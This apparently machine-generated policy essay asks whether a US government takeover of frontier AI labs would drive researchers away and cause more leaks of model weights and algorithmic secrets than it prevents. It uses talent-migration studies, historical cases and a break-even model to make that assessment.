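The best evidence on fear of suspicion comes from the China Initiative, a Justice Department program that ran from 2018 to early 2022. It was meant to counter Chinese economic espionage, but it often pursued academics who hadn't disclosed ties to Chinese institutions. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin et al., 2022) reports that the program openly investigated about 150 academic scientists and charged about two dozen.

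Xie and colleagues looked for scientists with Chinese surnames who first published from an American institution and later from a foreign one. SCCEI's *Reverse Brain Drain?*, a Stanford summary of the study, reports that departures rose from 900 in 2010 to 2,621 in 2021, with a 75 percent increase after the initiative began. In 2021, two-thirds of those who left went to mainland China or Hong Kong, up from 48 percent in 2010.

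The initiative can't explain all of that increase. Returns to China had already reached three to five times their 2005–2010 level by 2018, because Chinese universities were offering more money and better jobs. A different count, in Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US*, found that the number of ethnically Chinese scientists returning from all foreign countries rose from 31 in 2004 to 1,409 in 2022. The 75 percent figure compares the years before and after 2018 without a comparison group, so it also includes this trend and any effects of the pandemic.

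Xie and colleagues also surveyed 1,304 researchers of Chinese origin at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. Of these, 61 percent had thought about leaving the country, and 72 percent didn't feel safe as academic researchers. The survey didn't use a random sample, and Xie and colleagues warn that its likely biases exaggerate the initiative's effect. They also say that very few researchers had gone back to China compared with the number who stayed.

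Two other studies used comparison groups. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) examines the National Institutes of Health, which began investigating foreign funding of its grant holders in 2018. It compares 35,140 life scientists who had collaborated with researchers in China to 78,086 whose foreign collaborators were all in other countries. The pandemic affected both groups, so it is a less likely explanation if the first group's output falls further than the second's.

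Scientists with Chinese collaborators published about 2 percent fewer medical and life-science papers than expected, and citations to those papers fell by about 10 percent. Jia and colleagues found only "suggestive evidence" that these scientists were also more likely to leave the country. So the investigations may have done more damage by disrupting the work of scientists who stayed than by driving others out of the country.

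Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science*, matched 6,926 scientists who had often published with Chinese colleagues to 13,685 similar ones who hadn't. By the end of 2021, 92 percent of the first group were still publishing, compared with 95 percent of the second. There had been no significant difference before 2019. The losses were concentrated in fields such as engineering and computing. But the study counts people who stopped publishing, so it would miss a professor who moved to Beijing and kept writing papers, and it would include one who stopped publishing after joining a secretive American company.

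For AI, the best evidence is Sheehan and Zhuang's follow-up of 100 elite researchers with first degrees from Chinese universities. Of the 13 who left American institutions between 2019 and 2025, ten went to Chinese ones and three elsewhere. Sheehan and Zhuang classify employers by headquarters location, so they could have counted someone at Microsoft's Beijing laboratory as having stayed.

Thirteen percent in six years is not obviously higher than normal. *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave* (Shvadron, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) traced people with American science and engineering PhDs through their publications and found that about 10 percent left the United States within five years and 25 percent within 15. The 15-year figure was between 20 and 30 percent for graduates who had worked on AI. These rates have been stable for decades.

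All of these scientists could legally continue most of their research. A Chinese engineer whom the government shut out of her own project would have a much stronger reason to leave, so these figures are probably far too low for people in her position.

### Qian Xuesen

The most famous case of an excluded scientist is Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket engineer who came to the United States in 1935. He helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, worked on secret weapons during World War II, and applied for American citizenship in 1949. In June 1950 the government revoked his clearance because the FBI believed he had been a communist in the 1930s. Qian denied it, and no good evidence has emerged that he was a spy.

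Without a clearance he couldn't do much of his work, so he decided to go back to China. Customs officials seized his papers, and immigration officers arrested him and held him for about two weeks. The government then ordered his deportation but forbade him to leave, partly so that his knowledge of American weapons would go out of date. He spent five years largely confined to the Los Angeles area. The United States let him go in 1955, during negotiations in which China released captured American airmen.

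China put Qian in charge of its new missile research institute the following year. China launched its first domestically built missile, a copy of a Soviet design, in 1960, and fired a missile carrying a live nuclear warhead in 1966. Qian also helped start the program that put a Chinese satellite into orbit in 1970.

Qian probably sped up the Chinese missile program considerably, but nobody can say by how many years. China also had Soviet missiles to study and, until 1960, Soviet engineers to explain them. Five years of confinement made his American secrets less useful, but he could still plan a large program and train people to carry it out.

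Some scientists who came under suspicion stayed in the United States. Oppenheimer lost his clearance in 1954 and remained in Princeton. Federal agents arrested Gang Chen, an MIT engineer, in 2021, and he kept working at MIT after prosecutors dropped all the charges a year later. But Song-Chun Zhu, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, left for China during the China Initiative and became dean of an AI institute at Peking University.

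Qian's story shows that excluding one person can be a very serious mistake, but not how often that happens. Sheehan and Zhuang's sample is a better guide to frequency, though a small one. Of the ten researchers who went to China, two founded companies, two took leading positions at large technology firms and five became professors at top universities. One founder, Yang Zhilin, earned his PhD at Carnegie Mellon. His company, Moonshot AI, makes the Kimi models, which are among the best that anyone can download.

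### Where could they go?

Researchers who left could most easily move to another American company. If the government took over only one lab, the others would start hiring its staff within days. If it took over all of them and banned private frontier work, researchers could still build products on older models, design chips or join trading firms. A non-citizen could do any of these jobs without a clearance if an employer sponsored her visa. The country would then lose her frontier research even though she stayed.

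Allied countries could take some of the rest. London already has many experienced AI researchers because DeepMind has its headquarters there, although a takeover of Google might include DeepMind. Europe's main weakness is retention. It keeps 60 percent of its elite AI researchers, compared with 89 percent for the United States, according to Stan (2026) in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*.

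China has become a much more attractive place for its own citizens to work. Stan reports that the share of elite AI researchers working in China rose from 27 percent in 2022 to 41 percent in 2025, while the share working in the United States fell from 46 to 34 percent. Most of that change seems to come from people who stayed in China rather than people who returned.

The Chinese government also recruits abroad. Just Security cites Qiming, a state talent program, and reports that Beijing has also tried to recruit leading researchers with no ties to China. It has introduced a visa for scientists and offers generous grants. But the headline of The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) suggests that foreigners have been slow to accept. A Chinese engineer who lost her job would be much easier to recruit than a French one.

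Past migration suggests that most researchers who left wouldn't go to China. Of the US doctorate recipients, both American and foreign, who left the country within five years of graduating, about half went to Asia and a third to Europe. Around 40 percent of those who moved to East or South Asia chose China, so China received roughly a fifth of the total. That share would be much higher after a takeover that mainly excluded Chinese nationals.

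### What contracts can and cannot stop

California courts have refused to enforce most non-compete clauses since the nineteenth century, so a private lab there, such as OpenAI, can do very little to stop a researcher from resigning on Friday and starting at Anthropic on Monday.

Secrecy agreements still apply after someone leaves, and trade-secret law forbids taking confidential files or using confidential methods, but neither covers a person's general skill. If a researcher has learned from a hundred failed experiments which ideas are hopeless, a court would have trouble separating her employer's secrets from her own judgment. California courts also reject the argument that an employee who knows a secret will inevitably use it in her next job.

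Enforcement depends on whether the employer is willing to sue. Liguori told the BBC that she was in principle barred for life from criticizing Google, but she gave the interview anyway.

The government has stronger tools. Everyone who gets a clearance signs a lifelong secrecy agreement and can go to prison for disclosing classified information. Congress could also override California's rule with a federal one. It already bars some former intelligence employees from working for foreign governments for at least 30 months. But a researcher who leaves before she gets a clearance has signed nothing with the government, and an American court order would have little effect once she is in Shanghai.

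### How much would the lab lose?

The number of researchers who leave understates the loss, because much of what they know is tacit knowledge, meaning skill that they use but haven't written down. An engineer may recognize from the shape of a graph that a training run is about to fail, without being able to state a rule. A new employee can learn this by working beside her for six months, but not by reading her notes.

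The nuclear weapons program shows what can happen when those people leave. The government stopped making a secret warhead material called Fogbank around 1989. When it needed more in the 2000s, it had kept few records, and most of the people who knew the process had retired or moved on. Engineers rebuilt the process, but the material didn't work properly. They later found that the original process had depended on an impurity, which modern equipment was removing. The people who first made Fogbank hadn't known the impurity mattered, so they couldn't have written it down.

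The risk rises quickly as more people leave. Suppose the imaginary lab relies on 100 separate skills, that three people have each skill, and that departures are spread evenly. If 46 percent of the staff leave, the chance that all three holders of a skill go is:

0.46 × 0.46 × 0.46 ≈ 0.10

The lab would therefore lose about ten of its 100 skills entirely. The table compares three cases, all with assumed departure rates.

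| Case | Who leaves in the first year | Departures | Skills with nobody left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only a core of 300 jobs is classified, and pay stays the same | A quarter of the 120 non-citizens moved out of the core, and 5% of everyone else | 74 | Probably none |
| The whole codebase is classified, and pay stays the same | All 400 non-citizens and 10% of citizens | 460 | About 10 |
| The whole codebase is classified, and pay falls sharply | All 400 non-citizens and 30% of citizens | 580 | About 20 |

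Six times as many people leave in the second case as in the first, but the expected number of lost skills is about 240 times as high. The real losses could be worse, because friends often leave together and the three people who share a skill may all come from the same country. A good handover would reduce the losses, but once the code is classified, an excluded researcher can only describe her work from memory because she can't open the files to show anyone.

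If the lab loses a year of one person's work with each departure, to allow for hiring and training a replacement, it loses 460 staff-years in the second case. The loss may be larger, because a lab can normally hire from its competitors, but if the government took over every lab at once, they would all be looking for American citizens with the same rare skills.

OpenAI's recent history is more reassuring. Meta recruited heavily from it in 2025, and roughly 18 of the 44 people on the unofficial list of Meta's superintelligence group had worked at OpenAI. OpenAI still makes some of the world's strongest models, and Meta has not overtaken it. So a large lab can apparently survive losing a dozen or two elite researchers when it is free to replace them, but it doesn't follow that a lab could survive losing nearly half its staff in a year.

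For published research, the country also keeps part of the benefit when a scientist leaves. Shvadron and colleagues found that American patent owners make about 70 percent of the patent citations to papers that scientists wrote before leaving the United States, and 50 percent of those to papers they wrote afterwards. Frontier labs don't publish their best methods, so the United States would probably gain much less from what a former OpenAI researcher invented at a secretive lab abroad.

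### Does AI make the staff replaceable?

AI now writes most of the code at the leading labs and does a growing share of their research. Supporters of a takeover could therefore argue that losing staff matters less than it did for the Manhattan Project. A model can read the whole codebase, explain it to a newcomer and search years of experiment records to find out why a colleague made a strange choice. It can also take over much of the departing engineers' routine work.

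This is a good argument about most of the staff. Suppose 100 researchers each direct enough AI agents to use 1 percent of a lab's computing power, and 46 of them leave. If the other 54 can each direct nearly twice as many agents, the lab still uses all its computing power.

But each remaining person now decides how the lab spends almost 2 percent of its computing power instead of 1 percent. If one of them keeps choosing bad experiments, the lab wastes nearly twice as much as before. Automation makes the loss of forty average programmers easier to absorb, but the few people with excellent judgment about what to try next become harder to replace, and losing one would hurt the lab more than before.

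Safety work may be an exception even among ordinary staff. Managers would be unwise to rely entirely on the models to check whether the AI's research is sound and whether the models behave as intended. Turner did safety research, and Kirsch partly blamed what he saw as Google's inadequate preparation for developing superintelligence safely. Biddle also mentions a wave of researchers who quit other jobs because they feared that AI might turn against humanity. If people like them are the most likely to resign, a project could lose safety researchers faster than it loses programmers.

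AI also lets researchers who leave do more for a new employer. An analyst quoted in *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026) worries that restrictions on movement stop "the tacit layer" of knowledge from flowing between countries. A researcher who does move can now use that knowledge with much less help. Qian had to train a workforce before China could build what he had in mind. A researcher who remembers a valuable training method could now describe it to coding agents and have them write and test a version, perhaps in weeks.

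The Hoover Institution (2026) studied the 356 people who wrote the seven main papers of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese lab. Eighty had worked or studied at an American institution, and most of those are now in China. These eighty were also the most cited group. But the study covers only people who wrote papers for a Chinese company, so it can't show what share of Chinese researchers go home. Among the authors with known careers, 53.5 percent had never had a post outside China, which suggests that DeepSeek could have found good researchers without any returnees.

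A researcher who left for China would still need many chips to test her ideas at full scale, and American labs have better access to them. She wouldn't need to bring a model with her, because Moonshot and other Chinese companies already let anyone download theirs.

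## Could a takeover cause the leaks it is meant to prevent?

A takeover could cause more leaks than it prevents if the government took over a lab before vetting its staff and the lab's secrets mattered for only another two or three years. Leaks would probably become more frequent while the staff, computers and rules were all changing, and the finished project's better security would take time to offset them. If the secrets stayed valuable for five years, or if the labs already leak as badly as some of their critics believe, a takeover would probably reduce the total number of leaks.

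### The argument and who has made it

The argument that a takeover would backfire has four premises:

1. A lab's secrets are more likely to leak during the absorption period than they are now.
2. The finished project would leak less than the lab does, but only once the absorption period is over.
3. Nobody can take back a secret after a rival has it.
4. The secrets won't matter for long enough for the finished project to prevent as many leaks as the absorption period added.

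Therefore the takeover would cause more leaks than it prevented.

The disagreement is mostly about how much would leak during the absorption period and how long the secrets will matter. Hardly anyone would dispute that the theft of a secret can't be undone.

Few people have made this argument in print. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a rough research note, concludes that it is unclear whether merging all Western AGI work would make model weights harder to steal. It does not discuss staff who fail vetting or quit. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* warns about a careless project, but the warning concerns the project's design in general.

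The claim that hurried vetting and departures would cause leaks is mostly an inference from clearance data and older secret programs. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) comes closest to making it. He expects state-level security to "severely impact recruitment and retention, and the speed of R&D", because researchers would face questions about their sex lives and drug habits, need approval for trips to conferences, and be barred from tools like Slack. But he treats this as a loss of talent and speed, not as a source of leaks, and he still ranks a national project as more secure than a private lab or a project shared with allies.

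### Five ways for secrets to get out

A project that followed the clearance rules strictly would have almost no staff on its first day, so its managers would have a strong reason to let people start work unchecked. Investigators also cut corners when they are rewarded for speed. The Justice Department alleged that USIS, once the government's largest background-check contractor, passed off at least 665,000 investigations as complete between 2008 and 2012 when it hadn't properly finished them. Waived or sloppy checks threaten both model weights and algorithmic secrets, because the people managers most want back at work are the ones doing the core research.

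Departing staff mainly threaten algorithmic secrets, because a lab can revoke their access to the weights but they will still remember its methods. Rivals already try to recruit people with this knowledge. Aschenbrenner writes in *Situational Awareness* that, according to friends of his, the Chinese company ByteDance emailed almost everyone named on Google's Gemini paper and offered them very senior jobs. A takeover that excluded hundreds of researchers at once would make such recruiting much easier.

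China has a cruder way to keep its own people from leaving. Harris and Harris cite reports that DeepSeek made some employees hand in their passports. The United States could not easily take the passport of an Indian engineer who has committed no crime and whom it has just barred from her job.

People who stay but resent the takeover could leak whatever they have access to, which for core staff includes both weights and methods. An engineer who lost his shares and his closest colleague in the same month, and now has security officers reading his messages, might leak for revenge or, like Snowden, because he thinks the public ought to know. *Safety Features* proposes a dissent channel in which a representative argues an anonymous employee's safety concern before a panel of experts, who must resolve it. That could give a worried safety researcher an alternative to calling a journalist, but it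 would do little for someone who is angry about money.

A takeover also gives access to new people, including officials, auditors, guards and builders, any of whom could be a source of leaks. Harris and Harris report that several teams have studied whether existing data centers can be upgraded to resist a determined state, and have tentatively concluded that they can't. If they are right, the project would have to copy the weights to a new building or leave them in one that isn't secure enough. Some components for a new building are available only from suppliers in China.

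The clearance forms would be worth stealing. Aschenbrenner writes that state hackers have already stolen 22 million security clearance files from the US government. A similar theft after a takeover would show a foreign intelligence service which AI researchers have debts or parents in China.

Finally, rivals might see the takeover coming and act before the defenses were ready. Forethought argues that a single project could provoke earlier and more serious attacks, leaving less time to build the defenses. Harris and Harris's sources all agreed that the project couldn't hide its energy use, so China would know about it from the start. The weights are the more urgent worry here because a hacker can copy them in one operation, but a rival would also try harder to recruit staff.

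Aschenbrenner's own reasoning supports this point. He thinks the labs have been lucky, because China's leaders haven't fully grasped how much AGI matters and so haven't tried their hardest to steal it. Seeing an American president seize a lab in the name of national security would remove most of their doubt about its importance.

### The case that a takeover would still help

The labs may already leak so much that nine bad months would hardly matter. Aschenbrenner describes researchers gossiping at San Francisco parties and secrets that a passer-by could read through an office window. He also points out how little skill it took to steal from Google, probably the best protected of the labs. Linwei Ding pasted code into Apple's notes app and saved it as PDFs.

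A former OpenAI researcher told Harris and Harris that the company went months without addressing two security holes that together would have let someone access and copy some of its most valuable technology. A former senior intelligence official told them that unpublished Google research had become widely available to university students in China. Harris and Harris conclude that Washington should assume the Chinese government has every algorithmic secret the American labs have. If that assumption is correct, departing staff have almost nothing left to leak.

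The assumption is very strong, and Harris and Harris base it largely on unnamed sources. It also creates a problem for their own side, because if Chinese intelligence has people inside every lab, a takeover would bring them into the project with everyone else, and vetting would miss some of them. The project would probably take on more spies from labs that leak more today.

The most detailed public plan for a takeover also has to explain what happens to researchers who fail the vetting. It acknowledges that a project faces "hard choices" about such people and says that executive powers could help, but the published version blacks out the details of this part of its answer to the departure problem.

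Supporters can also argue that no company can defend itself against a determined state. A security expert told Aschenbrenner that China could probably still steal the weights of AGI after an all-out private effort to protect them, if that were its top priority, and that only something like a government project could bring the chance below 10 percent. Competition makes private security worse, because a lab that accepts a 10 percent slowdown for the sake of security falls behind its competitors, even though the country would be better off if every lab accepted one. Aschenbrenner would rather slow research to 90 percent speed and keep the results than go at full speed and lose them all.

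The labs have become more careful since he wrote that. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes a Financial Times investigation from November. OpenAI has hired from the CIA and put turnstiles and "tented spaces" in its offices. At Meta, even senior vice-presidents need approval to enter the superintelligence group's building. Anthropic has recruited former intelligence staff to watch for insider threats, and it said in its share filing that it expects people to keep applying for jobs under false identities.

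None of this shows that leaks have fallen. OpenAI hired an FBI veteran to run its corporate security in August 2025, and a year later someone allegedly bugged its executive conference room. According to *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* (Borja, 2026), prosecutors have since found dozens of recordings of company meetings and conversations. The accused engineer has pleaded not guilty.

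Supporters of a takeover can also reply that the government could threaten people with prison for talking, which no lab can do. That threat would deter many researchers who leave, but not one who had already moved to Beijing. A law like the one on nuclear weapons data could cover people who never signed a secrecy agreement, but the government couldn't enforce it against her either.

Old methods may also lose their value quickly. Harris and Harris credit DeepSeek with three fairly simple techniques, all since published, that together made training more than ten times as efficient. If a rival can discover such techniques itself, a leak may only speed up the discovery by a few months. But supporters of a takeover can't rely much on this argument, because it also makes the secrets less worth protecting. Aschenbrenner argues the opposite, that today's secrets "can be used for every training run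 in the future". If he is right, a takeover protects something very valuable, but each researcher who leaves can also do more damage.

Aschenbrenner gives an example of a single secret that mattered. In 1940 Enrico Fermi measured how well graphite would work in a nuclear reactor, and Leo Szilard begged him not to publish the result. Fermi lost his temper but eventually agreed. A few months later the German physicist Walther Bothe made the same measurement, got it wrong and concluded that graphite wouldn't work. The German program pursued heavy water instead, which was much harder to get. Aschenbrenner says this doomed the German bomb. That is probably too strong, since Germany also put far less money and manpower into the work, but the secrecy still helped even though it came late. Szilard, a Hungarian, persuaded Fermi, an Italian, without any government takeover, and neither man was an American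 citizen at the time.

### When would a takeover break even?

A simple calculation shows what the two sides need to believe. Suppose a lab can expect h0 serious leaks a month now, h1 a month during an absorption period of T months, and h2 a month afterwards. Over H months in total, a takeover reduces leaks only if the extra ones during the absorption period are fewer than the ones it later prevents:

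(h1 − h0) × T < (h0 − h2) × (H − T)

For illustration, take 0.02 leaks a month now (about one every four years), 0.05 during a nine-month absorption period, and 0.005 afterwards:

- Extra leaks during the absorption period: (0.05 − 0.02) × 9 = 0.27
- Leaks prevented in each later month: 0.02 − 0.005 = 0.015
- Months needed to make up the difference: 0.27 ÷ 0.015 = 18
- Break-even point: 9 + 18 = 27 months after the takeover

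Staff who leave could also cause a one-off increase in leaks. If they add 0.15 expected leaks, the project needs (0.27 + 0.15) ÷ 0.015 = 28 months to catch up, and the break-even point moves to month 37.

All five inputs are guesses, but public cases allow a rough check on two of them. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have had three well-known incidents between them since May 2022: Ding's thefts, a hacker's theft of technical details from an OpenAI discussion forum in 2023, and the alleged bugging. Three incidents in about 165 lab-months is 0.018 a month for each lab, close to the guess of 0.02. The true rate is probably higher, because thefts by the most skilled thieves go undetected.

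The leak rate assumed for the finished project, 0.005 a month, looks optimistic compared with the Manhattan Project. At least three people at Los Alamos spied for the Soviet Union in the roughly 28 months between its opening and the end of the war. That is about 0.1 spies a month, twenty times the assumed rate. Modern secret programs have much better locks and records, but they don't publish their failures, so nobody outside can say whether 0.005 is realistic.

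The table shows what happens to the 37 months if one input is half or double its original value.

| Input | Original value | Break-even if halved | Break-even if doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly leaks now | 0.02 | 111 months | 16 months |
| Monthly leaks during absorption | 0.05 | 22 months | 67 months |
| Length of absorption | 9 months | 24 months | 64 months |
| Monthly leaks afterwards | 0.005 | 33 months | 51 months |
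| One-off leaks from departures | 0.15 | 32 months | 47 months |

The current leak rate matters most. If the labs leak 0.04 times a month, a takeover should take well under two years to prevent more leaks than it causes. At 0.01 a month, it should take more than nine years. Much of the disagreement over security is therefore about a number that the labs don't publish and may not know.

The estimated loss from departures could be wrong by far more than a factor of two, even though it looks least important in the table. Suppose 200 excluded researchers come from countries of concern, 20 of them join labs there, and each has a one in ten chance of passing on a valuable method. That gives 2 expected leaks instead of 0.15, and moves the break-even point to month 160. This overstates the damage, because the 20 would know many of the same methods, and a rival gains little from learning one twice.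 But even 0.5 expected leaks would delay the break-even point to about five years.

The combined figure also hides a large difference between weights and methods. Suppose the original numbers divide like this:

| | Now | During absorption | Afterwards | One-off loss | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 0.01 | 0.015 | 0.002 | 0 | 15 months |
| Algorithmic secrets | 0.01 | 0.035 | 0.003 | 0.15 | 63 months |

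With these numbers, a takeover prevents more leaks of weights than it causes after little more than a year, but takes five years to do the same for methods. The split between weights and methods is another guess, though its direction seems right, since guards and hardware can protect a file without anyone's cooperation. Aschenbrenner may be right that the methods need protecting first, but a sudden takeover would take longer to protect them than the weights.

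If models keep getting more powerful, a leak three years from now could also do far more harm than one next month. Counting every leak after the absorption period as twice as harmful reduces the original 37 months to 23. But a rival who steals a method early has longer to use it.

### Short horizons and late vetting

The argument against a takeover is strongest when little time remains before AI becomes decisive. Suppose officials expect that to happen in two years, and another leak after that wouldn't change much. With the original inputs and the one-off loss, the lab would have 0.48 expected leaks over those two years without a takeover and 0.68 with one. Over five years, it would have 1.2 without a takeover and 0.86 with one, so the takeover would prevent more than a quarter of the expected leaks.

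This is awkward for supporters, who want a takeover soon mainly because they believe superintelligence is close. They can answer that, besides preventing leaks, a takeover might give the government control over how anyone uses the models, or stop the labs from racing each other. Those may be good reasons for a takeover, but they are separate from the argument about leaks.

Late vetting prolongs the absorption period, so the extra leaks accumulate, and it puts managers under more pressure to waive the checks. If absorption takes 18 months instead of nine, the break-even point moves from month 37 to month 64. If faster private checks of the kind Harris and Harris want cut absorption to three months, and those checks are just as good, the break-even point comes at month 19. Aschenbrenner expects the government to demand a security crackdown eventually, and thinks it will slow the labs' research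 far more if it comes all at once than if they tighten security gradually.

### Three ways to take in a lab's staff

The government could exclude everyone without a clearance on the first day. Very few people could then leak anything new, and any spy among the excluded staff would lose access, so the weights would be well protected. But the lab would have almost nobody to do the research, and its algorithmic secrets would be poorly protected because hundreds of people who know its methods would be looking for work.

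The government could instead give everyone provisional access and vet them while they work. Research would continue and few people would leave. But any spies already in the lab would also keep their jobs, and rivals would have even more reason to attack the project. To include non-citizens, the president would have to change the access rules or delay classifying the work.

Some protections could reduce that risk without depending on anyone's clearance. After Edward Snowden's leaks, the National Security Agency began requiring two authorized people to approve high-risk tasks and monitored its staff for unusual behavior, according to AI Frontiers. A lab could do both from the first day of a takeover, but neither would stop a researcher from describing a method in conversation.

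A phased entry would vet the core staff before the takeover and move people into the classified project as they passed. Belfield proposes something similar for a project shared with allies. That project would start as a pilot alongside the private labs, expand if the pilot went well, and bring in the remaining labs only near the end. The government would do this by steering the newest chips to the project rather than banning private work. Because the labs would keep operating in the meantime, researchers waiting for clearances, or unable to get them, would still have jobs.

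The table compares the three using the same nine-month absorption period and the same leak rates before and after it. The other numbers are assumptions. Phased entry includes six months of vetting beforehand, when the leak rate rises to 0.03 because rivals might notice the preparations.

| Approach | Monthly leaks during absorption | One-off leaks from departures | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate exclusion | 0.03 | 0.30 | 35 months |
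| Provisional access for all | 0.06 | 0.05 | 36 months |
| Phased entry with prior vetting | 0.03 | 0.05 | 28 months, counted from the start of vetting |

Exclusion and provisional access come out almost equal because exclusion causes leaks through departures and provisional access causes them through unvetted staff. Someone who thinks most leaks come from spies among the staff should prefer exclusion, while someone more worried about what former staff know should prefer provisional access. Phased entry does better than both despite its late start. If early vetting also shortened the absorption period to three months, phased entry would break even after 18 months.

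Phased entry works only if the excluded researchers have a reason to stay. *Safety Features* suggests they could work on a team developing ways to check whether countries are keeping to an AI treaty. The team could sit outside the core project, with less strict clearances, because its technology is less sensitive than the models. The government could also pay excluded researchers to stay. Paying 400 of them $1 million a year each would cost $400 million. Harris and Harris put the largest cloud companies' expected spending on infrastructure in 2025 at $300 billion, so these payments would be a small part of the project's budget. Some researchers would still leave, whatever the salary, because they wanted to do frontier research.

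Phased entry also takes time that officials may not have. If they discover that someone is copying the weights, they can't spend six months vetting people before they act. They could instead lock down the weights that night, cut off the people they suspect, and let everyone else keep working under close supervision while background checks begin. That would deal with the theft without sending hundreds of innocent researchers to look for other jobs.
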